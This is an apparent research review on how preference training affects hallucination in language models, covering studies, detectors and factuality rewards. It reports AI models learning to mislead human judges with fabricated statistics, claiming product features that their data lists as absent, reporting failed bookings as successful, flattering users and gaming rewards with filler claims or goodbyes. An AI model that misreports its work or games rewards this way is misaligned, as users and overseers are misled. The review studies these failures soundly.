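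Results from the 70-billion-parameter model support this explanation. For factual requests, Lin and colleagues replaced the human answers in the SFT data with the pretrained model's own answers. Biography accuracy after SFT rose from 44.7% to 49.5%, and the model followed instructions about as well as before. Adding a factuality reward to the DPO stage also helped.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) found that standard DPO frequently increased hallucination. The rate rose from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B, from 7.2% to 9.2% in Gemma-2-9B and from 9.8% to 14.2% in Gemma-2-2B. These are small open models from 2024, so the results may not carry over to today's commercial assistants.

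### Wrong answers that people accept

An assistant can also become more misleading without making more mistakes if its mistakes become harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Llama-2-7B was given questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, and had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice.

The researchers trained it with PPO, using two reward models. One had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the other from people's judgements of similar arguments. In a separate programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model received a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated human checkers, who had relied on a few simple tests of their own in a pilot study.

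People then judged outputs from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had the full passage and three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The last column in the table covers only the questions both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Outputs people approved | Outputs people misjudged | Wrong outputs people accepted |
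|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were correct about as often as before, so the extra approval was largely undeserved. With the task-specific reward, the readers' judgments were less accurate than chance.

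Invented figures were part of the reason. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with fabricated statistics on the economic benefits of free access to research. The reader agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model had also fabricated evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, so it was easier to reject.

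Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that these results came from training that was far from ordinary, so they may not show that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward models never received the passages. As a result, the generator had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could judge only how plausible an argument sounded.

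Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the improvement came from access to the full passages.

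Chandna and colleagues replicated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the study with human judges. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly might still defend its remaining wrong answers more convincingly than before.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that truncation is common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. Some deployed reward models, including Kuaishou's, do score text without access to the source.

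The original results are still good evidence of what can happen when the reward is computed without the source and the generator is given too little of it, but they are weak evidence that preference training misleads people when the reward and the generator both have the information they need.

### Claims that users cannot check

Shopping assistants often know more about a product than the customer does. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had learned to satisfy customers immediately. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard for their truth.

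In a simulated shop, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature but could see only the prices. The assistant's product information listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or did not mention it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed the feature was present.

| Product information | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
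| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Some of the claims about unmentioned features might have been true by luck. But when the product information listed a feature as absent, the trained model still claimed the product had it in about two-thirds of cases.

Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the model had become confused about the facts or had stopped reporting them. They asked it a multiple-choice question about each feature and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

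index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its beliefs, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated. The index measures indifference to the truth rather than dishonesty in general. Its formula ignores the sign of the correlation, so a model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0.

Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). Part of such a rise can come from the model saying "yes" more often, because answers that are nearly all "yes" vary little with the model's beliefs. The figures for absent features are easier to interpret because they compare the model's claims directly with information it had.

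Unverified claims rose by 55.6% in the shopping task, but by only about 9.4% across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistants and by 4.2% on political questions. Another language model identified these claims, and people asked to do the same often disagreed with one another. The study shows that rewarding immediate satisfaction can greatly reduce accuracy in one task, but it is only weak evidence of a similar effect across general chat.

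Before the training, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements reduced the value of customers' purchases by similar amounts. Afterwards, the misleading statements did more harm than the unverified claims. A shop that removed every unsupported claim would still leave customers exposed to the misleading ones.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested an assistant that had to make a booking. The booking tool returned an error, but the user, played by another language model, could see only the assistant's messages. Users tended to give negative feedback if the assistant mentioned the error.

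The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this feedback with a version of Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO resembles DPO but learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model learned to report that failed bookings had succeeded, since it could earn a high reward as long as the user believed it had made the booking.

One attempt to filter the training data used GPT-4o mini to remove conversations that it judged harmful before each round of training. This could stop the assistant from claiming to have made bookings that it hadn't, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. A fact-checker might find nothing false in such a reply, though the user still doesn't learn that the booking tool failed.

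Faults can also be confined to a small group of users. In another setting, a chatbot advised people tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and only 2% of these users rewarded it for encouraging the behavior. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity did not change. The setting involved harmful advice, not factual errors, but the result suggests that an average error rate could miss a fault affecting one user in 50.

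Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected harmful behaviour to be rewarded, and no real users took part. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the problem was not limited to one small Llama model. In real use, a traveller would discover the false claim only after giving a thumbs-up, like the buyer of the supposedly silicone watch case.

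### Feedback from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that people can add to a reply from Meta AI. Only about one message in 1,000 receives one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with helpfulness and safety rewards based on expert annotators' judgements. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, giving the Love reward a different weight in each.

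In a live test, the version with a small weight received 9.7% more Love reactions than the version with none, and the version with a larger weight received 28% more. Helpfulness fell by about 4% and 16% respectively. The replies became more cheerful, and the share containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the larger one. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye when the user didn't want to leave.

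This is clear reward hacking, but it is not evidence of factual drift, because Han and colleagues compared the three versions on reactions, helpfulness and safety, not factual accuracy. They describe the Love reward as mainly capturing positive tone. A heart on a friendly but mistaken reply would still count in that reply's favour. They recommend using the reward alongside separate checks, including one for factuality.

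In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, a few days after releasing it. The update had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept this tendency in check.

The episode has some bearing on accuracy, because an assistant that endorses a user's mistaken belief is making a false statement. But OpenAI's explanation covered flattery and agreement, not invented names or figures. The episode supports the idea that user ratings can push a model in a bad direction, but it does not show how many factual errors they cause.

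### Hallucination as guessing

Models could also make things up even if people didn't prefer invented details. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination begins in pretraining and persists because the usual tests reward guessing.

The argument about pretraining starts with a simpler task, deciding whether a statement is true. In the case of birthdays, half the statements give a person's correct date and half give a random wrong one. A language model can do this task by accepting a statement whenever it assigns that statement a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that:

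generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

For each person there are two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's own statements and true statements pass the probability threshold. It is usually small after pretraining. If δ is close to zero and the model misclassifies 10% of the statements, at least 19% of the answers it generates must be wrong.

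A model cannot work out one person's birthday from another's, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appears exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if every date in its training data is correct. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also notes that false statements can become more probable than true ones when the correct facts are rare or inconsistently worded.

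None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant, which could learn to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues blame the problem on the way developers measure progress. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a model scores higher on average by guessing, even when it is only 10% sure.

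"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it would score better by saying "I don't know".

The proof about pretraining is strong within its assumptions. The argument about tests is less certain, because it shows that guessing raises scores but not how much those scores influence the training of real assistants. The study also did not test whether the penalty reduced hallucination by training the same model under both scoring rules.

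### Separating guessing from preference

Guessing and preference training overlap as explanations, because people's ratings can also reward guessing. Hosking and colleagues' raters penalised refusals more than factual errors, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that reward models inherit annotators' frequent preference for confident answers over hedged ones. An assistant trained on such ratings would learn to guess even without exam-style tests.

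The clearest way to check whether ignorance explains a model's false claims is to ask it questions whose answers it already has. A model that guesses only when it is unsure should have no reason to make more false claims on these questions. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, however, false claims about features listed as absent rose sharply. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, the assistant reported success even though it had received the error message. Ignorance can't easily explain either result, although both experiments used feedback from users who couldn't see whether the claims were true.

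For questions the model can't answer, it is useful to compare how often it declines before and after training. If the extra errors come from guessing, they should appear mainly on questions the model used to decline. If they come from a preference for detail, errors should also increase on questions it answered both times, because the answers contain more claims. The longer biographies in *FLAME* fit the second pattern, though each added detail could itself be a guess.

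Pretraining can explain which facts a model is likely to get wrong, but it can't by itself explain why errors increase afterwards. For example, gaps in the training data make biographies of little-known people difficult, and a reward for long answers leads the model to write more about them anyway.

Kalai and colleagues reproduce a result for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. The result rules out pretraining as the whole explanation for overconfidence, but doesn't show whether the reward favoured guessing, a confident tone or something else.

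A more decisive experiment would train three copies of a model from the same starting point: one on ordinary ratings, one on ratings of answers matched for length and detail, and one on ratings in which "I don't know" gets proper credit. If the third copy made far fewer errors than the others, guessing would be the better explanation; if the second did, the preference for detailed answers would be. To run this experiment on current commercial assistants, outsiders would need access to the versions from before preference training.

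### When preference training improves accuracy

Preference training has also made models more truthful. InstructGPT, which went through both SFT and preference training, made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that supplied the necessary information. Reviewing earlier work, Kalai and colleagues report that RLHF and DPO have reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

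Raters have a reasonable chance of recognising common misconceptions. Many people know that the Great Wall of China isn't visible from the Moon, so a model that repeats the myth will lose some comparisons. Far fewer know where a minor actress went to school. Training on ratings can therefore reduce familiar mistakes while encouraging the model to add obscure details that nobody checks.

When Chandna and colleagues gave the generator and the reward model the full source passage, training on a general preference reward improved accuracy by 23 percentage points. Wen and colleagues also rewarded their models for correctness itself. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often than those of models trained on the imperfect rewards.

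## Checking names and figures against a source

Most of the error rates in these experiments come from automatic detectors, which compare a text with evidence and mark what the evidence doesn't support. Developers can also use detectors to filter out bad drafts. Filtering is harder than measuring error rates, because a generator in training will drift towards whatever errors the detector misses.

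A new version of the dumpling example shows how the main methods differ. Suppose the video's caption reads "Meilin folds 58 dumplings in a minute at a market stall while her sister Jiayi keeps time", and the generator writes "Jiayi folds nearly 60 dumplings a minute". The name is wrong because Jiayi only kept time, but the rounded figure is fair. An ideal detector would flag "Jiayi" but not "nearly 60".

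### Matching names and numbers

The simplest detector lists the names and numbers in the notification and searches the caption for each one. Here it finds "Jiayi" in the caption and wrongly accepts the name, then wrongly flags "60" because it can't find that number. It would do better at catching an invented mention of a pop star whose name isn't in the caption, which is the kind of error that worried Kuaishou.

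Rounding rules can reduce the false alarms. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a system that extracts measurements from papers on solar cells and deletes any figure it can't find in the original. It accepts 21.3% if the paper contains 21.30, 21% or 0.213, and 0.548 volts if the paper gives 548 millivolts. Even this rule would reject "nearly 60". A rule that allowed a 5% difference would accept it, but would also accept a plain mistake such as "56". And if the caption mentioned that a tray costs 60 yuan, the program would match "nearly 60" to the price.

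Looking for implausible details without the source is unlikely to help much. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) compares human errors with those of language models. Most of the wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones, and the wrong names often belonged to the same kind of person as the right ones, such as one former Japanese prime minister in place of another.

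False alarms can also distort measurements of factual drift. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), one pattern matcher gave an untuned model a hallucination rate of 17.9%, mainly because the model had repeated phrases such as "remained stable" from its source. If training made a model paraphrase less, a matcher like this would show a false improvement in faithfulness.

### Entailment models and question-and-answer checks

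An entailment model takes a source and a sentence and estimates whether the source supports the sentence. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) describes two widely used ones, AlignScore and MiniCheck. AlignScore splits the source into chunks, scores each sentence against every chunk and combines the scores. Developers trained MiniCheck on synthetic examples, some of which they made by deleting sentences from a document so that it no longer supported a claim.

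A good entailment model should give the notification a low score, because the caption says Meilin did the folding. But the score applies to the whole sentence, so it doesn't show that the name is the problem, and a filter would throw out the fair figure too. A weaker model might pass the sentence because nearly every word in it has a counterpart in the caption.

Scores can also change when only the wording does. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tested six automatic measures on summaries reworded to keep their meaning. All six scored some of the reworded summaries differently from the originals, though MiniCheck's scores changed very little. Another measure, UniEval, consistently failed on sentences that used a negation to express the same meaning.

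Question-and-answer checks, such as QAGS from 2020, compare a text with its source one question at a time. One model writes questions about the text, another answers each one twice, once from the text and once from the source, and a program compares the answers. "Who folds the dumplings?" gives "Jiayi" from the notification and "Meilin" from the caption, which catches the error and shows where it is. "How many does she fold in a minute?" gives "nearly 60" and "58", which a strict comparison would wrongly flag.

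The result depends heavily on the questions. If the only question about Jiayi were "What does Jiayi fold?", the model might well answer "dumplings" both times, and the wrong name would pass. With good questions, the method can work well on names. *PlainQAFact* (2025) describes a check of this kind for plain-language medical summaries. When a program swapped medical terms for other real ones, the check had about a 90% chance of scoring an intact summary above an altered one.

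All of these methods test faithfulness, so they would pass a notification that repeated a mistake in the caption.

### Splitting a text into claims

Lin and colleagues evaluated biographies with FActScore, which checks every claim in a text against a source such as Wikipedia. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that this treats every claim as verifiable, whereas much ordinary writing also contains opinions and advice. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only the verifiable claims, searches Google for each one, and has a model judge whether the results support it.

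The notification might yield two claims, "Jiayi folds dumplings" and "Jiayi folds nearly 60 dumplings a minute". The web probably has nothing on either sister, so VeriScore would find no support for either claim. That would catch the wrong name, but a correct notification about Meilin would fail too. VeriScore could also pass a notification that wrongly names a pop star who never appears in the video, if a search showed that the star once folded dumplings on television.

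Checking claims by search therefore tests factuality. The same split can test faithfulness if the checker uses the caption as evidence. The checker would then reject both claims, the second only because it repeats the wrong name. One mistake would count as two false claims, so error counts from methods that split texts differently aren't directly comparable.

VeriScore also combines accuracy with coverage, using formulas that *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out:

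precision = supported claims / all claims

coverage = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

The coverage term compares the number of supported claims in an answer with K, the typical number for that kind of question. Without this term, a model could get a perfect score by making one safe claim. But a less accurate answer can get a higher combined score. If K is 20, an answer with ten correct claims and no false ones scores 0.67, while an answer with 15 correct claims and five false ones scores 0.75.

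Searching for every claim is slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), an average response of 14 sentences contains 23 verifiable claims, and VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches to check it, which take roughly 100 seconds. That is fast enough for an evaluation but too slow for scoring every draft in a large training run.

### How accurate detectors are

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of errors that it flags. For detectors that mark the exact words at fault, researchers often count characters, as *SOPO* (2026) does. If the true error is "Jiayi" and a detector marks "Jiayi folds", its recall is 100% because it marks all five wrong characters, but its precision is 45% because it marks 11 characters in total. Its F1 score, which combines the two, is 63%. A detector can therefore find every error and still get a mediocre score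 because it marks too many words.

Huang and Lane tested seven detectors on 6,461 texts in which people had marked the unsupported words. The table gives precision and recall for flagging whole sentences, averaged over the texts in each set. RAGTruth and FaithBench are collections of texts written by language models.

| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth texts from structured data | FaithBench summaries |
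|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth | 85% / 84% | 78% / 75% | 36% / 34% |
| MiniCheck | 72% / 75% | 43% / 67% | 42% / 37% |
| AlignScore | 62% / 64% | 25% / 43% | 38% / 34% |
| GPT-5 mini with reasoning | 55% / 61% | 58% / 77% | 55% / 47% |

The detector trained on RAGTruth does best on RAGTruth and loses more than half its precision and recall on another set of summaries. Huang and Lane found that it had learned the error rate in its training data and kept flagging errors at about that rate. Another detector, trained on question-and-answer data in which 96% of the examples contained an error, flagged far too much when errors were rare. GPT-5 mini, which had no special training for the task, was the most consistent. The results for structured data matter for advertising, where the source is often a product record rather than prose.

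Some of GPT-5 mini's apparent mistakes are errors in the human labels. The model found at least part of 75% of the marked errors. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 examine the ones GPT-5 mini missed completely, and it attributed 64% of them to faulty labels. Experts didn't check those verdicts, but true recall is probably higher than the benchmark shows.

Detectors also tend to do better on planted errors than on natural ones. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to mark the exact words that were unsupported. On Wikipedia pages with planted errors, its precision was 84% and its recall 80%. On RAGTruth, where the errors came from models' ordinary output, its precision was 60% and its recall 55%.

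The same study shows why an F1 score alone can mislead. On answers containing computer code, MiniCheck reached an F1 of 67%, with 100% recall and 50% precision. About half of those answers were wrong, so a detector that flagged every answer would get the same result.

Few benchmarks report numbers and names separately. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 sentences that cite a passage from a scientific paper. When given the passage and run with reasoning turned on, the models separated correct from incorrect citations with F1 scores of 92% to 97%. Nearly half of the incorrect citations were easy to identify because the passage contained nothing to support them.

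The models also had to name the type of error. Their F1 scores were 73% to 87% for wrong numbers but 39% to 55% for wrong names and other swapped terms. These scores understate detection, since a model got no credit if it detected a wrong name but chose another label. Still, the models' written reasoning showed that they tended to silently correct a wrong term and then accept the sentence.

Rounding was also a problem. One sentence gave a difference of 300 annotations when the actual difference was 278. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated 278 but accepted 300 as "a reasonable approximation", although the human annotators had marked it as an error. "Nearly 60" is easier to defend because "nearly" shows that the figure is rounded.

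Detectors for specialised text can be weaker on numbers. In *FRED* (2025), small models trained to find errors in financial documents performed poorly on numerical errors and tended to miss errors more often than they flagged correct text.

Detection is harder without a source. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models could find, from memory, errors planted in English encyclopedia passages and answers. Accuracy ranged from 54% to 85%, where always answering "uncertain" would score 50%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, located the wrong words with an F1 of 73%, and 12 of the 14 models had an F1 below 50%. Web search helped the five smaller models tested with it, but it couldn't fully make up for what a weak model didn't know.

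Other detectors look for signs that the generator is uncertain. These often fail when a model is confidently wrong (Alansari and Luqman, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, 2025), a particular concern after preference training that rewards confidence. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports about 70% recall for classifiers that read a model's internal activity, with 10% of correct items wrongly flagged. These classifiers look for invented names, dates and citations, so they could easily miss the error about the sisters, who are both real.

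### Why average accuracy is not enough

In the earlier calculation, 2% of the starting model's drafts contained a fabricated celebrity name, the name added 0.5 to the reward, and training with β = 0.1 raised the share of drafts with a fabrication to about 75%. Suppose a detector rejects 90% of the drafts with a fabrication and none of the clean ones. If it screens the starting model's drafts, 0.2% of the accepted texts still contain a fabrication.

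Training changes this. The fabrications that the detector misses, 0.2% of the original drafts, still gain the factor of 148, so at the optimum their share is:

0.002 × 148 / (0.002 × 148 + 0.98) ≈ 0.23

Nearly a quarter of the texts now contain a fabricated name, but all of them pass the detector, so a developer who used it to measure the error rate would get zero.

| Fabrications caught | Left before training | Left at the optimum |
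|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | 75% |
| 70% | 0.6% | 48% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 23% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 0.002% | 0.3% |

The detector would have to catch 99.3% of fabrications just to hold them at the original 2%. Missed fabrications do less harm under best-of-n selection. With 16 drafts and the detector that catches 90% of fabrications, the worst case is about 3%.

The calculation assumes that the detector always classifies the same text the same way, so training can keep exploiting the same mistakes. This is realistic when the mistakes follow a pattern. For example, a matching program might catch every celebrity absent from the caption but miss every name that the caption mentions in another role. If 90% of fabrications were of the first kind, the program's average recall would be 90%, and all the fabrications left after training would be of the second kind. A developer therefore needs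 to know the recall for each kind of error that can raise the reward, especially the kind the detector catches least often.

Recall measured before training may also be too optimistic, because a detector, like a reward model, can fail on texts unlike its training data.

False alarms can do harm too. If the detector also rejected a tenth of the clean drafts at random, the share of fabrications would rise slightly, from 23% to 25%. If it mainly rejected fair rounding such as "nearly 60", training would steer the generator away from rounded figures, including helpful ones.

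### Audits and held-out detectors

Developers can test a detector before they rely on it. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) plants errors of increasing severity in answers and checks whether the evaluators' scores rank the answers by severity. With the dumpling caption, for example, the score should fall if a developer swaps the sisters' names or changes 58 to 85, but not if they change 58 to "nearly 60".

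To find errors that nobody thought to plant, people have to read fresh output from the trained generator beside its source. They should concentrate on texts that passed the detector, which include any errors it missed, and read a smaller sample of rejected drafts to count the false alarms. If 23% of the accepted texts were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain at least one error more than 99% of the time. Ruling out a low error rate takes far more reading. If careful reviewers found no errors in 300 texts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and lowering that limit to 0.2% would take about 1,500 texts without an error.

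Developers need to repeat the audit as training continues, since a clean result applies only to the version of the generator that wrote the texts. They also need to decide in advance what counts as an error. Even with written definitions, Liu and colleagues' two annotators often disagreed about the type of error. Their agreement on two sets of sentences was 0.63 and 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

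Between audits, a second detector that isn't used in training can check many more texts. Suppose it catches 90% of the fabrications that the first one misses. At the optimum, it would flag about 21% of the accepted texts while the first detector flagged none, which would be a clear warning. But the second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. Like Meta's two reward models, two detectors with the same training data or instructions may make the same ones. If the first detector is a matching program, a question-and-answer check would be a better second detector than another matching program, because it could catch the swapped sisters.

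A held-out detector also becomes less independent each time developers use its score to choose a checkpoint or adjust training. This selects for texts that pass the detector, though much less strongly than reinforcement learning would, so the detector will gradually undercount errors.

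## Adding a factuality reward to training

A detector's verdicts can become part of the reward, so that a generator loses points for unsupported claims while it learns what people like. At Huawei, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, used this approach to train models both to summarise documents faithfully and to write creatively. A single judge model supplies both parts of the reward. It marks any passages that the source does not support and compares the quality of the writing with a reference answer:

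reward = 1 + writing score, if the judge marks nothing

reward = −(length of marked passages / length of text), if it marks anything

This is a hard gate, because a text with any marked passage gets no points for good writing. A summary with an invented name would lose its whole writing score as well as the 1 point for faithfulness, even if the name made up only 2% of the text.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on about 3,700 summarising and question-answering tasks and 3,000 creative writing prompts. The share of creative prompts fell from 95% to 5% over the course of training. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last two columns are scores on Arena-Hard, a test that uses a language model as judge.

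| Reward | Summaries flagged | Answers flagged | Creative writing | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| Faithfulness only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Writing only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| Average of the two | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8% | 5.6% |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5% | 12.4% |

The writing-only row shows clear factual drift in summaries. The number of flagged summaries rose from 61 to 202 on the same 831 documents. The outputs also grew steadily longer during this training, which gave each summary more chances to contain an error.

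HARPO did better than the average of the two rewards on summaries and general prompts, but the gate may not be the reason. When Yu and colleagues kept the gate but mixed the creative and factual prompts in fixed proportions, the judge flagged 4.1% of summaries and the creative score was 23.7%, both slightly worse than with the averaged reward. They don't make clear which mix the averaged reward used. If it was the fixed one, most of HARPO's advantage came from the order of the training data. Order certainly matters, since moving from factual to creative prompts instead raised the flagged share to 9.6% and the creative score to 34.3%. Yu and colleagues ran each version only once.

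They also used the same judge to train the models and to measure their errors. The judge caught only 61% of the summaries that people had labelled as containing a hallucination, so HARPO's true error rate is probably higher than 1.1%.

### Why accuracy rewards favour saying less

The model trained only for faithfulness soon started giving short, cautious answers, and its creative score fell by almost half. An invented example shows why. Someone asks about a little-known actress, and the model can give up to five facts. It is very likely to be right that she was an actress but likely to be wrong about where she went to school. The table adds the facts one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be correct.

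| Facts given | Chance that the newest is true | True facts expected | Expected share true | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 95% | 1.94 | 97% | 94% |
| 3 | 90% | 2.84 | 95% | 85% |
| 4 | 70% | 3.54 | 89% | 59% |
| 5 | 40% | 3.94 | 79% | 24% |

If a model writing about an actress is rewarded for the share of its claims that are true, it can get the highest reward by saying only that she was an actress. A reader would learn far more from four facts about her.

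In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of five published methods. A method called FAITH produced the highest share of true claims in biographies, but its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the original model. Fine-tuning on short answers had caused this collapse in length before FAITH's reward was applied, but a developer who looked only at the share of true claims would have ranked this model first.

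### Precision, detail and relevance

At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to block the obvious shortcuts with a reward in three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × win

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that a faster version of VeriScore marks as supported. The log term rewards detail. The last term is meant to keep the answer relevant. In it, "win" is 1 if a language model rates the answer above a reference answer and 0 otherwise.

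The 1 added to T prevents division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. In the actress example, the first term is highest with three facts (0.710, compared with 0.495 for one). When the detail term is added with λ = 0.1, the highest-scoring answer has four facts.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most accurate answers to 3,000 synthetic questions, then trained it on about 4,000 more with a variant of GRPO. The table gives averages over six tests. GPT-4o judged the win rate against the original model.

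| Reward | Share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

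The combination of precision and detail scored best on the factual measures, but GPT-4o judged those answers the worst. The model had padded them with true but mostly irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The relevance term largely solved this but lowered precision by 1.6 percentage points. The main published model uses precision and relevance but sets the weight on detail to zero. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that, in general, each extra reward component gives the generator something new to exploit, as the detail term did here.

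Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant statements, which they call "filler claims", in about two-fifths of the long answers from the retrained models. The reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* rose with the number of filler claims. But the model without this training also produced them, and excluding irrelevant claims from the scoring lowered its precision by about 7 percentage points on biographies and 13 on general requests.

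Their attempt to reproduce Meta's result raised precision on biographies only from 35.8% to 36.9%. It used about a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so it is weak evidence against the method. More worryingly, they could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five methods. On shared tests, the only significant improvements over the untrained model were a small one from Meta's method and one from FAITH that was an artefact of its very short answers.

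### Judging the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a simpler signal, the binary retrieval-augmented reward, in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. A language model compares the whole answer with passages from web pages. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise, so an answer with one contradicted claim gets the same reward as an answer with ten.

This reward has no term that encourages detail. In the actress example, the chance of a perfect answer falls from 99% with one fact to 24% with five, so the reward alone favours saying almost nothing, and the KL penalty is needed to preserve detail.

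Suppose the starting model writes a detailed answer nine times in ten and a short one otherwise, and that 20% of the detailed answers and 90% of the short ones pass the check. With a weak KL penalty, the exact solution removes nearly all the failing answers but keeps the passing ones in their original proportions, so two-thirds of the answers would still be detailed. If only 1% of the detailed answers passed, as might happen with an obscure subject, the detailed share would fall to 9%.

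With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. The researchers used 0.003 for their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter one, so the safe value apparently depends on the model.

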